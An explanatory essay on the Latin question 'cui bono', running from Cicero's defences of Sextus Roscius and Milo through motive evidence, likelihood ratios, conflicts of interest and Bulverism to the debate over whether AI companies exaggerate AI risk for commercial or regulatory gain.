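# Cui bono: asking who benefits, from Cicero's courtroom to the motives of AI companies

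## Asking who gained from an act: Roman trials and modern investigation

*Cui bono?* is a Latin question, usually translated as "who benefits?" or "who gained by it?", that people ask to find a motive for an act or a statement. It began in the criminal courts of the Roman Republic. Lawyers, detectives and historians ask it to work out who did something. People also ask it when deciding whether to believe someone who gains if others agree. This use has become common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where critics ask what companies, campaigners and funders stand to gain from their warnings or reassurances. The phrase joins two datives, *cui* ("to whom") and *bono* ("for a good"), so it means "to whom was it a benefit?" English speakers sometimes misread it as "what good is it?"

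Cicero credited the question to Lucius Cassius Longinus Ravilla, consul in 127 BC. Jurists remembered Cassius as a "hanging judge", according to a University of Vermont commentary by the classicist Barbara Saylor Rodgers. In 113 BC the Roman people made him special prosecutor of three Vestal Virgins accused of unchastity, after the priests had acquitted two of them, and he secured their condemnation.

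Cicero quoted the question in at least three speeches and gave a reason for it in the first. According to the Latin text on Sententiae Antiquae, a website on classical literature, Cassius used to ask *cui bono fuisset*, "to whom it had been a benefit", because nobody turns to crime without hope of gain. That reason doesn't quite match the question, which is about who benefited after the crime rather than who hoped to gain before it. For an investigator, a motive is a reason someone had, before acting, to want a result. A benefit that merely followed is not in itself a motive, and much of the trouble with the question comes from confusing the two.

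### The murder of Sextus Roscius

Cicero made that slide in his first surviving criminal speech, at the age of twenty-six. In 81 BC someone killed Sextus Roscius, a rich landowner from the town of Ameria, on a street in Rome as he returned from supper. Sulla, then dictator of Rome, had published lists of condemned men, the proscriptions. Anyone could kill a man on the lists and claim a reward, and the state confiscated the victim's property. Sulla had closed the lists on 1 June, before the murder, but somebody seems to have added Roscius's name after his death. Chrysogonus, a powerful freedman of Sulla's, then bought the confiscated estate. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, Cicero puts its value at six million sesterces and the price at two thousand.

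Two kinsmen of the dead man profited from the sale. Titus Roscius Capito received three of the best of the thirteen farms. Titus Roscius Magnus, whom Cicero calls simply Titus Roscius, took over the rest as Chrysogonus's agent and drove the dead man's son, also named Sextus, out of the house. When the son protested, he was tried for killing his father, a crime whose penalty was to be sewn into a sack and drowned.

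Everyone agreed that the son had been in the country on the night of the murder, so the prosecutor, Erucius, argued that he had hired the killers. The motive, Erucius said, was that the father disliked his son and was thinking of disinheriting him. In Perseus's text, Cicero replied by asking how anyone knew this, since the father had neither disinherited his son nor told anyone he planned to. The objection was fair, but it removed only the son's reason to act quickly, because he stood to inherit thirteen farms even if he and his father had no quarrel.

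In J.H. Freese's 1930 translation of *Pro Sex. Roscio*, Cicero then turns the question on the accusers. He tells Erucius that the prosecution has failed to show that the son had a motive, and that he can show that Magnus had one. He argues that a judge like Cassius would hardly need to ask who had profited, since the accusers held the property and the defendant was a beggar. He adds that Magnus was greedy and reckless, had been poor before the murder, and had been the dead man's enemy. He then asks whether the killer was more likely to be the man the murder had made rich or the one it had ruined.

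Cicero then turned to opportunity. Magnus was constantly in Rome at the time, and the son had not been near the city for years. Magnus might object that many other people were in Rome too, but Cicero answered that the court had only to decide which of two men was more probably guilty. The argument was a weak answer to the actual charge, because a man who hires killers need not be present. Rodgers observes that Cicero never dealt with his own assumption that only Rome had assassins for hire.

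His account of what happened after the murder is better evidence. The first person to bring the news to Ameria was Mallius Glaucia, a dependant and friend of Magnus. Glaucia travelled through the night and arrived before daybreak. He went first to Capito, although the dead man had a wife, children and a house in the town. Four days later the news reached Chrysogonus in Sulla's camp, and the sale followed. A messenger ready to leave at once is about what one would expect if Magnus had planned the killing, and the overnight journey to Capito needs explaining if he had not. A less guilty explanation is that Magnus heard of the death that evening and saw at once how he could profit from it. But the ride still adds to the case, because it is evidence that does not depend on who ended up with the land.

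The argument from profit is weaker. The son was poor at the time of the trial because other people had taken his inheritance, using a list that had officially closed. He could hardly have foreseen that. If he had been planning a murder, he would have expected to inherit, and his later poverty doesn't show otherwise. Rodgers goes further in a note on the estate, arguing that before the father died the motive "existed especially, and perhaps solely, for Roscius", meaning the son, and that Cicero steered the jury away from that period and towards what happened afterwards.

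The case against Magnus has the opposite defect. In the introduction to the University of Vermont's *Cicero Pro Roscio Amerino* (2015), Rodgers reports T.E. Kinsey's objection that the two kinsmen could profit only through the arrangement with Chrysogonus, which came after the murder, so they could not have known beforehand that they would gain from it. Rodgers thinks this objection is excellent but not conclusive. It relies on Cicero's chronology, which may be wrong about when the deal was struck, and other men had already used the proscriptions to get property, so the kinsmen could have planned to do the same. Rodgers also allows that unknown people may have killed Roscius for reasons unconnected with any of his relatives, a possibility that suited neither side in court.

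The son was acquitted, and scholars still disagree about whether he did it. A conference abstract, *The Guilt or Innocence of Cicero's First Client*, describes a recent shift towards suspecting him, including Andrew Dyck's argument that his guilt best explains the oddities of the speech. The abstract itself concludes that he was innocent, because an ambitious young man would not have published a speech commemorating his success in freeing someone who had killed his father. This reasoning applies *cui bono* to Cicero. It suggests that Cicero expected his readers to think the son innocent, but it doesn't show that he was. Cicero later wrote that an advocate may defend what is plausible even if it is not true, and he mentioned his defence of Roscius in the same passage.

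### The death of Clodius

Nearly thirty years later Cicero used Cassius's question again to defend Titus Annius Milo, and for this case a fuller account of the facts survives to compare with his speech. Milo and Publius Clodius led rival gangs in Rome. In January 52 BC Milo was standing for consul and Clodius for praetor, the office one rank below. On the 18th their parties met on the Appian Way, and Clodius was killed. Cicero told the jury that the only issue was which man had laid an ambush for the other.

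In *Pro Milone*, Cicero asked "Who stood to gain?" (in N.H. Watts's 1931 translation) and answered that Clodius did. With Milo dead, Clodius would have served as praetor under consuls who would let him do as he liked. Cicero argued that Milo had lost by Clodius's death, because voters had backed Milo out of fear of Clodius, and without that fear his campaign was in difficulty. The prosecutors argued that Milo had gained, because Clodius had stood between him and the consulship. Each side could argue that the other man stood to gain, as is usual in a feud.

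Cicero also added a qualification to the test. He told the jurors to remember that self-interest never drives a good man to crime, while even a trivial gain will often drive a bad one to it. A juror who accepts this has already decided the case on character and no longer needs to ask who gained. Any gain to Milo does not count against him, because he is good, and even a small prospective gain is enough to count against Clodius.

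Asconius, an ancient commentator who had access to official records, thought both sides were wrong about the ambush. In R.A. West's abridged translation of the *Commentary on Cicero's Pro Milone*, he describes the fight as an accident. Gladiators at the back of Milo's column began to provoke Clodius's slaves. When Clodius turned and glared at them, a gladiator named Birria put a javelin through his shoulder. A general fight broke out, and Clodius's men carried him to an inn. Only then did Milo order his slaves to drag Clodius out and kill him. He reckoned that Clodius would be a serious embarrassment to him if left wounded, and that his death would be an enormous satisfaction, even allowing for the punishment.

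So Milo did have a motive, but he acted on it at the inn. The argument about who would have profited from an ambush concerned a plan that, on this account, neither man had made. Cicero had a clear reason to argue it that way since, as Olli Salomies points out in *A Note on the Speeches of the Prosecutors in Cicero's pro Milone* (2013), he had nothing to gain by dwelling on what happened once the fight had started. Salomies also suspects Cicero of taking the prosecutors' words out of context. Cicero quotes them as saying that Milo acted from hatred and in anger, and treats this as a claim about the ambush. Anger fits the order to kill a wounded enemy much better than the cool preparation of an ambush, and Salomies suggests that the prosecutors were describing the order.

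The jury convicted Milo by 38 votes to 13. According to Asconius, the jurors seem to have accepted that Milo knew nothing of the first wound and to have been more interested in the order he gave afterwards. *Further Commentary Notes*, an anonymous set of notes on the speech for students, calls Cassius's maxim a "very unoriginal approach" with an undeserved reputation. That is harsh, because the maxim would have correctly pointed to Milo if applied to the scene at the inn.

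### Working through the question properly

Judging by the two trials, an investigator can improve on Cicero's method by first listing everyone who stood to gain, not only the two people the lawyers are discussing. The list should include gains other than money (Milo's was mostly satisfaction and relief). It should also have an entry for people nobody has thought of, since a street murder in a violent city may have nothing to do with the victim's heirs.

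An investigator next estimates what each person stood to gain and lose, as that person would have seen it beforehand. Roughly, a suspect's expected gain is the chance that the act succeeds multiplied by the value of success, minus the chance of punishment multiplied by the harm punishment would do. This must be compared with what the suspect would have had by doing nothing, which is why the disinheritance mattered so much in the Roscius case. A son secure in his inheritance only gets it sooner by killing his father, while a son about to lose it gains the whole estate. The case against Magnus was weak because his expected gain was large if he could rely on Chrysogonus beforehand, but close to nothing if he could not.

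It also matters who could foresee the result and bring it about. Someone may profit hugely from an event they had no means of causing, or from later decisions by other people that no one could have predicted. Chrysogonus gained more from the death of Roscius than anyone else, but even Cicero did not accuse him of planning it.

Anyone still on the list at this point has a motive and perhaps the means, which is a reason to look further. Magnus's greed adds little to the case against him if the evidence for it is that he took the land, because that mostly counts the same fact twice. The investigator now needs evidence that does not come from the benefit itself, such as a messenger on the road before dawn, a payment made before the event or an order that witnesses heard.

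A little arithmetic shows why a motive alone goes such a short way. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable it is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that investigators find a motive in 90% of culprits and in 30% of innocent suspects. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Now take a suspect against whom there was little to begin with, at odds of 1 to 20, and discover a motive. The odds become

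1/20 × 3 = 3/20.

The chance that the suspect did it has risen from about 5% to about 13%. That might well decide whom to interview first, but the suspect is still very probably innocent. A second piece of evidence, independent of the motive and ten times as probable if the suspect is guilty, would raise the odds to 30 to 20, or a probability of 60%, and that would be a much larger increase than the motive produced.

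On the same invented figures, a culprit lacks any discoverable motive 10% of the time and an innocent suspect 70% of the time. Finding no motive therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 7, which lowers the odds of guilt from 1 in 20 to 1 in 140. With these numbers, a careful search that finds no motive should change an investigator's estimate more than a search that finds one.

People tend to forget the 30%, but the ratio depends on it. If every suspect gained equally, as when five children inherit equal shares, a motive turns up in the innocent as often as in the guilty. The ratio is then 1, and asking who gained cannot help tell the suspects apart. The figure also rises with effort, because an investigator who has already settled on a suspect and goes looking for a motive will, given time, find one in most people. If the search turns up a motive in 60% of the innocent, the ratio falls from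 3 to 1.5.

### Motive in court and in intelligence work

Modern criminal law treats motive in much the same way. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM 2016 01* (2016) sets out the state's standard jury instruction on motive, number 370 in the CALCRIM series. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant had a motive, but jurors may consider whether there was one. The presence of a motive may count towards guilt and its absence may count towards innocence, but the instruction does not specify how much weight to give either.

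New York is more explicit about the limits of motive evidence. Under the state's evidence guide, New York Courts' *Motive to Commit an Offense*, motive alone is never sufficient to prove guilt, and a jury may convict without proof of a motive. According to a 1915 court decision, motive can strengthen other circumstances that already point to guilt. Its importance depends on the rest of the evidence. In 1896 the state's highest court thought motive "comparatively unimportant" where other proof was unmistakable, and in 1977 it held that motive often becomes "controlling" in a purely circumstantial case.

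The New York judges also came close to the likelihood ratio without the mathematics. In *People v Namer* (1956), prosecutors had used the fact that a man was violating his parole as evidence of a motive for possessing a pistol. The court rejected this, reasoning that evidence of motive must have a logical connection with the crime. Evidence that "points in one direction as well as in the other", and so has a likelihood ratio of 1, had no legitimate place in the proof.

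Intelligence analysts face the same problem with fewer witnesses and, often, an opponent who is trying to mislead them. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, recommends writing the competing hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then judging how well each item fits every hypothesis. Even a striking item is useless for choosing between the hypotheses if it fits all of them. Heuer compares such evidence to a patient's high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that the patient is ill but can tell little about which illness it is. Similarly, a motive shared by four hostile governments doesn't help an analyst work out which of them was responsible.

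Cyberattacks are a hard case because the attacker controls much of what the investigator sees. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists intent as one of five kinds of indicator, alongside the attacker's habits of working, the infrastructure, the malicious software itself and reports from outside sources. Investigators have good reason not to start with intent, because an attacker can fake a motive. In June 2017 a program now known as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, locking their computers and demanding $300 in bitcoin for each. The ransom demand suggested that the attackers were criminals after money. But the program had no working way to restore the files, which an extortionist needs in order to get paid, and in February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

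## Two errors: inferring a plot from a benefit, and answering a claim with a motive

The ransom demand in the NotPetya attack pointed to a motive that the attackers probably didn't have. A more common mistake is to infer a plot from a real gain. Military contractors profited after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 because the United States spent more on its armed forces. *Monocasual Explanation, and Cui Bono Inferences*, a textbook chapter from UEN Pressbooks, uses the conclusion that they therefore had a hand in the attacks as an example of a bad inference, since people often benefit from events they did nothing to cause.

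### From "they gained" to "they did it"

The accusation depends on four unstated assumptions. The contractors must have foreseen that an attack would raise military spending. They must have been able to arrange one, or to help the people who did. They must have intended it, wanting the money enough to accept mass murder and the risk of exposure. And they must have acted, for example by paying somebody. Sales figures from the following years are not evidence for any of these, except perhaps foresight, since an arms company can usually guess that a war will raise its sales.

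The probability that someone did it for the gain is the probability of all four together:

P(foresaw) × P(able, if they foresaw) × P(intended, if also able) × P(acted, if they also intended).

With invented figures of 50%, 10%, 10% and 50%, the result is 0.25%, or 1 in 400. Someone who infers guilt from gain alone is in effect assuming that all four figures are close to 100%.

Rumours about the stock market had more evidence behind them, because they concerned trades made before the attacks. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. A call option gains value when the price rises. On 6 September 2001, puts traded on the parent company of United Airlines outnumbered calls by more than twenty to one. On 10 September, puts traded on the parent of American Airlines outnumbered calls by six to one. The next day the hijackers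 seized two planes from each airline, and when the markets reopened on 17 September, shares in United's parent fell by 43% and shares in American's by 40%. Anyone who knew of the plot could have made a fortune by buying puts, and many people concluded that someone with that knowledge had done so.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, began looking into the trades on 12 September. Its investigators examined more than 9.5 million transactions and referred to the FBI every trade that had profited substantially from the attacks, a much lower threshold than usual. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official American inquiry, agreed that the airline trading looked highly suspicious but reported that each unusual trade proved to have an innocent explanation.

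A monograph by the staff of the 9/11 Commission describes how investigators traced the trades. A single American investment adviser, managing $5.3 billion, had bought 95% of the United puts on 6 September. Its managers expected airlines to do badly, partly because recent figures suggested that planes were carrying fewer passengers. But on 10 September they also bought 115,000 shares in American, thinking the price would fall no further, which would make little sense if they had known about the attacks. A Californian newsletter prompted much of the trading in American by recommending a particular put on Sunday 9 September. SEC staff interviewed 28 people who bought it the next day, and 26 gave the newsletter as their reason. A New York hedge fund that bought over a third of the United puts on 7 September also owned 29,000 United shares, and lost $85,000 overall.

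One wealthy European, trading through an offshore account, did make $5 million by betting against the American market. But he often made such bets, and had lost $8 million on them in the six months before the attacks.

These trades looked damning partly because of how they were noticed. In a market that size somebody is always betting on a fall, and after a crash all of them have gained. A profitable put therefore had a low likelihood ratio, since a great many innocent traders would have held one. To separate the guilty from the innocent, investigators had to ask about traders' other holdings and their reasons for the trade. Their conclusion is firmest for American markets, where a shell company can hide the owner of an account but not the trade itself. For trading abroad, they relied mainly on what foreign authorities told them.

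People sometimes benefit from events that nobody planned. The philosopher Karl Popper made this point in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he argued against what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that wars, unemployment and shortages happen because powerful people want them to. He observed that someone who urgently needs to buy a house doesn't want house prices to rise, but pushes them up a little by entering the market. Everyone selling a house nearby is then slightly better off, though nobody arranged it. Popper accepted that people do conspire, but thought they seldom get what they conspired for.

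Another philosopher, Charles Pigden, replied in 1995 that hardly anyone believes every social event is planned, and that refuting this belief doesn't refute any particular accusation of conspiracy. That seems right, but Popper's point is still useful as a narrower reminder that we would expect someone to gain from an event whether or not anybody planned it.

People may also differ in how readily they see intention. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) asked psychology students in London to describe what they pictured when they read twelve ambiguous sentences, such as "He set the house on fire" and "She kicked the dog". The students then marked each event as deliberate or accidental, and rated fifteen general statements about conspiracies. The 86 students with usable answers read about 7.5 of the twelve events as intentional, and those who saw more intention tended to agree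 slightly more with the conspiracy statements. The correlation was 0.22, so one measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The relationship was similarly weak in another group of 86 students.

This study was correlational, and as its authors acknowledge, believing in conspiracies may be what leads people to see intention. It also did not test the effect of a benefit. To do that, researchers would have to tell some participants that the man who set fire to the house had insured it, and see whether those participants were more likely to call the fire deliberate.

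It isn't foolish to suspect a plot. The attacks of 11 September were a plot, and the tobacco industry ran a long campaign to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Asking who gained is often a sensible way to begin. The SEC began that way, and it gave investigators a list of people to interview. It would have been an error to publish those names as culprits.

### Answering a claim with a motive

People who ask what a speaker gains from a statement can easily forget to ask whether it is true. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, found this habit so common that in the early 1940s he invented a name for it, Bulverism, and an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Ezekiel hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man. In A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words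 C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), the boy then realizes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument". A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains why they made the error.

In a passage on the website Futility Closet (2023), Lewis tells his readers to find out first, on logical grounds, which arguments break down, and then, if they like, to look for the psychological causes of the errors. Elsewhere in the essay he imagines doing his accounts and concluding that he has a large balance at the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum, because studying Lewis's state of mind won't reveal the balance. If the sum is wrong, wishful thinking may well be the reason.

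Suppose a landlord argues that a cap on rents would leave the town with fewer flats to let, and produces figures from ten towns that tried one. A tenant who says "you're a landlord" and won't look at the figures commits the circumstantial ad hominem, which is rejecting an argument because of the speaker's situation or interests. A second tenant hears that the landlord got the idea from his father and concludes that it must be false. She commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief true or false by where it came from, whether or not anyone has an interest in it. A third tenant commits Bulverism by assuming, without argument, that the cap would do no harm and then explaining how years of collecting rent have warped the landlord's judgement. In practice the three overlap, and one remark can involve all of them.

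The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton divided such arguments more finely. He used "circumstantial" only for a clash between what people say and what they do, as when a parent who smokes tells a child not to. He treated the charge of a vested interest as an accusation of bias. He did not think either was always a fallacy.

Whether answering a claim with a motive is an error depends largely on what the speaker is asking of the listener. The landlord's argument about rent caps consists of figures and a conclusion. Anyone can look up the figures and see whether the conclusion follows, and the argument would be just as good or bad if a tenant had written it. But suppose the same landlord tells someone viewing a flat that it has never been damp. This is testimony, and the visitor can only decide how far to trust him, so his wish to let the flat is a good reason for doubt.

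Many arguments contain some testimony. The landlord chose the ten towns, and may have left out five others where the cap did no harm. Or his case may depend on a statistical model that few of his readers could check, so most of them would be taking his word for it. His interest gives readers a good reason to look for missing towns or ask a statistician, but they can't tell from it what they will find.

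Cicero raised the same concern about testimony when he defended Sextus Roscius. Capito, who now held three farms that had belonged to Roscius's dead father, was expected to testify against Roscius. Cicero told the court that by ancestral custom even the most distinguished men did not testify in cases that concerned themselves, however trivial. Even Scipio Africanus, who had conquered a third of the world, would have refused, he said. Cicero was careful not to suggest that anyone would have disbelieved Scipio. The custom applied to honest and dishonest men alike, so a court could follow it without deciding whether a particular witness was honest.

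### How much an interest should count

Modern courts generally let interested people testify and let the judge or jury decide how much to believe them. The likelihood ratio helps with this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker who gains from alarm warns of danger 60% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. A speaker with nothing to gain also warns 60% of the time when the danger is real, but only 10% of the time when it isn't, which gives a ratio of 6. If a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of danger, or odds of 1 to 4, the interested speaker's warning raises that chance to about 27%, and the disinterested speaker's raises it to 60%.

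So the speaker's interest makes the warning much weaker evidence, but the listener should still be a little more worried than before. At worst, the speaker would give the warning whatever the facts, so the ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 20%. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker gave it more often when there was no danger than when there was, and a wish to profit from alarm does not normally have that effect. "They would say that, wouldn't they?" is a reason to go back to what one thought before they spoke, though people often use it as a reason to believe the opposite.

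Real interests can come close to that worst case. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Barnes and Bero also considered each review's quality, topic, date and peer-review status, and found that only the tie to the industry predicted the conclusion.

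Passive smoking is harmful, so the 94% is roughly how often these authors wrongly called it harmless. Even if they would have called it harmless every time it really was, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 100 divided by 94, or about 1.06. A reassuring review from one of them was therefore very weak evidence as testimony. The same conclusion from an author without such ties could have had a ratio of up to about 7.5.

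In medicine the effect of sponsorship is usually much smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a systematic review of drug and medical device studies, published by Cochrane. It combined 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to Sergio Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021). The review's abstract reports that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked. If 50 in 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would be.

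Some of that gap could be innocent, because a company may prefer to fund trials of products it already has good reason to think will work. That preference less easily explains a second result. In six of the papers, Lundh and colleagues could compare each study's conclusions with its results, and the two agreed less often when industry had paid (a ratio of 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.98). They concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks on a trial's methods do not explain. This limits the advice to judge an argument without regard to its author, since a reader can apply the usual checklist to a sponsored trial, find nothing wrong and still have some reason for caution.

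Readers sometimes discount a scientist's claim heavily when he has a stake in it. In an experiment led by the psychologist Ralph Barnes, 439 American students read a series of one-sentence scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018, *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*). Some claims came with a criticism, for example that the scientist had used no control group, or that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years. The students then rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose).

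Pointing out a flaw in the research moved the average rating 0.63 points towards opposition, and pointing out a conflict of interest moved it 0.59. In a second experiment, with 199 adults, the shifts were 0.57 and 0.83. The difference between the two criticisms was not statistically significant in either experiment. Calling the scientist sloppy, or saying that his degree came from a university with low standards, had no significant effect in either group.

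The consulting fees oddly counted for as much as the missing control group, though a missing control group is a defect in the evidence and the fees are only a reason to look for one. But the participants had seen no evidence and had only the scientist's word to go on, so it made sense to ask who was paying him. They also didn't necessarily come to believe the opposite. For one of the claims, the average rating without any criticism was 3.03, and a shift of 0.6 from there would leave people close to the midpoint of the scale, where someone with no opinion would be.

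Readers may also miss an interest unless somebody points it out. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 105 students, 110 people online and 105 members of the Australian public. Each person read sixteen short news items in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. In half of the items the critic had a stake, such as a job at a company that made weight-loss pills. The stake affected how far the students believed the original claim, but the other two groups largely ignored it. The 2018 experiment had stated the interest in a separate sentence, while these items mentioned it only in passing, as newspapers often do. That may account for much of the difference in results.

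### Four checks for an interested speaker

When a listener can't test a claim directly, checking whether the speaker's interest predicts that claim and not its opposite can help show how much the interest matters. A landlord has an obvious reason to oppose a rent cap and none to support one. But if a surgeon recommends an operation, a cynic can say that she wants the fee, and if she advises against it, that she is protecting her success rate. Motives that explain either answer equally well don't help the listener decide whether to believe the one she gave.

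One way to test whether an interest produced an opinion is to check which came first. If a landlord opposed rent caps as a student, when he owned no property and expected to own none, his opinion did not come from his rental income, though the income may have kept him from changing his mind. People also choose work that suits what they already believe, so a whole profession can share an opinion and a financial interest in it without the money having produced the opinion.

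A reader can also check whether well-informed people without the interest agree with the speaker. If they do, the interest matters much less. In 1998 this check would have served anyone reading about passive smoking very well, because so few authors without tobacco ties called it harmless. The outsiders need grounds of their own, though. Ten professors who all rely on the company's data add little to what the company has already said. In a small field, it may be hard to find anyone who knows the subject well and has never earned a living from it.

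The last check is whether they keep to the claim when it goes against their interests. American courts use a version of this. They normally exclude what an absent person said outside court, but they admit some statements so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them true. Keeping to a damaging claim is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people are often wrong. The damage also has to be real. A car dealer who points out a scratch on the door may lose very little, and the buyer may then be more willing to believe what the dealer says about the engine.

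## Testing the claim that AI companies exaggerate danger and the nearness of AGI

On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. He had previously worked at its rival OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives", and said this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

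A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of powerful AI. On 23 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended a UN Security Council meeting on the subject. Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Matt Stoller (2026) expected the listing within six weeks, at a valuation of several trillion dollars.

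The Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) repeated Cassius's question almost word for word: "What do they have to gain?" It suggested influence before the American midterm elections and money from the listings.

Critics have given more specific answers, which need different evidence. One is that danger advertises the product. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects this idea but summarizes it as the claim that an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to do a customer's office work. The timing gives the idea some support. The companies did not choose the date of Coxon's resignation, but they could still exploit it, and the Associated Press reported that they saw his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders. Two statements from OpenAI count against the idea, because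 a company trying to frighten investors into buying shares would be unlikely to make either. Altman said that month that an OpenAI listing would be "ill-advised" for now, and the company said it had paused training its most advanced models.

Another accusation is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, data centres or the use of AI in war. *AGI Hype*, an essay posted on an online forum, argues that companies do best by directing lawmakers' attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. If AGI never comes, lawmakers who prepared for it will have left companies to sell ordinary AI under loose rules, whereas a focus on ordinary AI would have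 reduced the companies' power. If AGI does come, the effect on the industry is unclear either way. The essay concedes that nobody can produce evidence of the companies' intentions.

That reasoning assumes that people who worry more about one danger will worry less about the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. Legislators have limited time, though, so talk of catastrophe could still draw a parliament's attention away from present harms.

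### Rules that keep rivals out

The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving any new trunk carriers (major airlines).

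Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 how such rules find support. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competitors. A politician could please both while mentioning only the Baptists. The two groups didn't need to conspire, since the Baptists meant what they said and the bootleggers could keep quiet. The bootleggers' profit also doesn't settle whether Sunday drinking did any harm.

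In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The next month the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's phrase to the campaign for AI rules. The bootleggers, in his account, were executives who would profit from a protected market. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to seek regulatory capture. Stoller, a critic of monopolies with quite different politics, now argues that the companies want to write their own rules. The libertarian magazine Reason partly agrees. Its article *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for making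 the industry more concentrated and less open.

Some of the accusers have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which strict licensing could hurt. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, lists him among the business figures whose accusations of regulatory capture seem self-serving. Dismissing his argument or Altman's because of self-interest alone would be Bulverism.

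Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet made money from their products and so had no market to defend. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the cost keeps most rivals out anyway.

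The interviewers did not pick a random sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI now have very large businesses to protect. Stoller adds that cheaper open-source models from China compete with them, and a licence could keep out a cheap rival that the cost of training had not stopped. The study shows that informed people in early 2024 mostly feared the opposite kind of capture, but it can't rule out that the companies had changed strategy by 2026.

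In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to hyping technology, and searched for them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They counted 249 instances and sorted the accompanying justifications into eleven kinds. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, and none was a warning that AI might destroy humanity.

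These counts depend heavily on judgement. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they did not agree on any mechanism before discussing it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The articles they studied also stop in March 2025, well before Amodei's call to slow down. Even so, if the industry relied mainly on fear of extinction to get its way, that coverage should show some trace of it.

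### Who else is worried, and since when

Alexander's reply to all three accusations fits the four checks for an interested speaker fairly closely. He begins with people outside the companies. A 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and about 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development.

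In the 2023 round of Grace's survey, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, ranged from 38% to 51% depending on how the question described the outcome. Researchers who worry may also be more likely to respond. But the worry predates the marketing, since 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome in the 2022 round, which was completed before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

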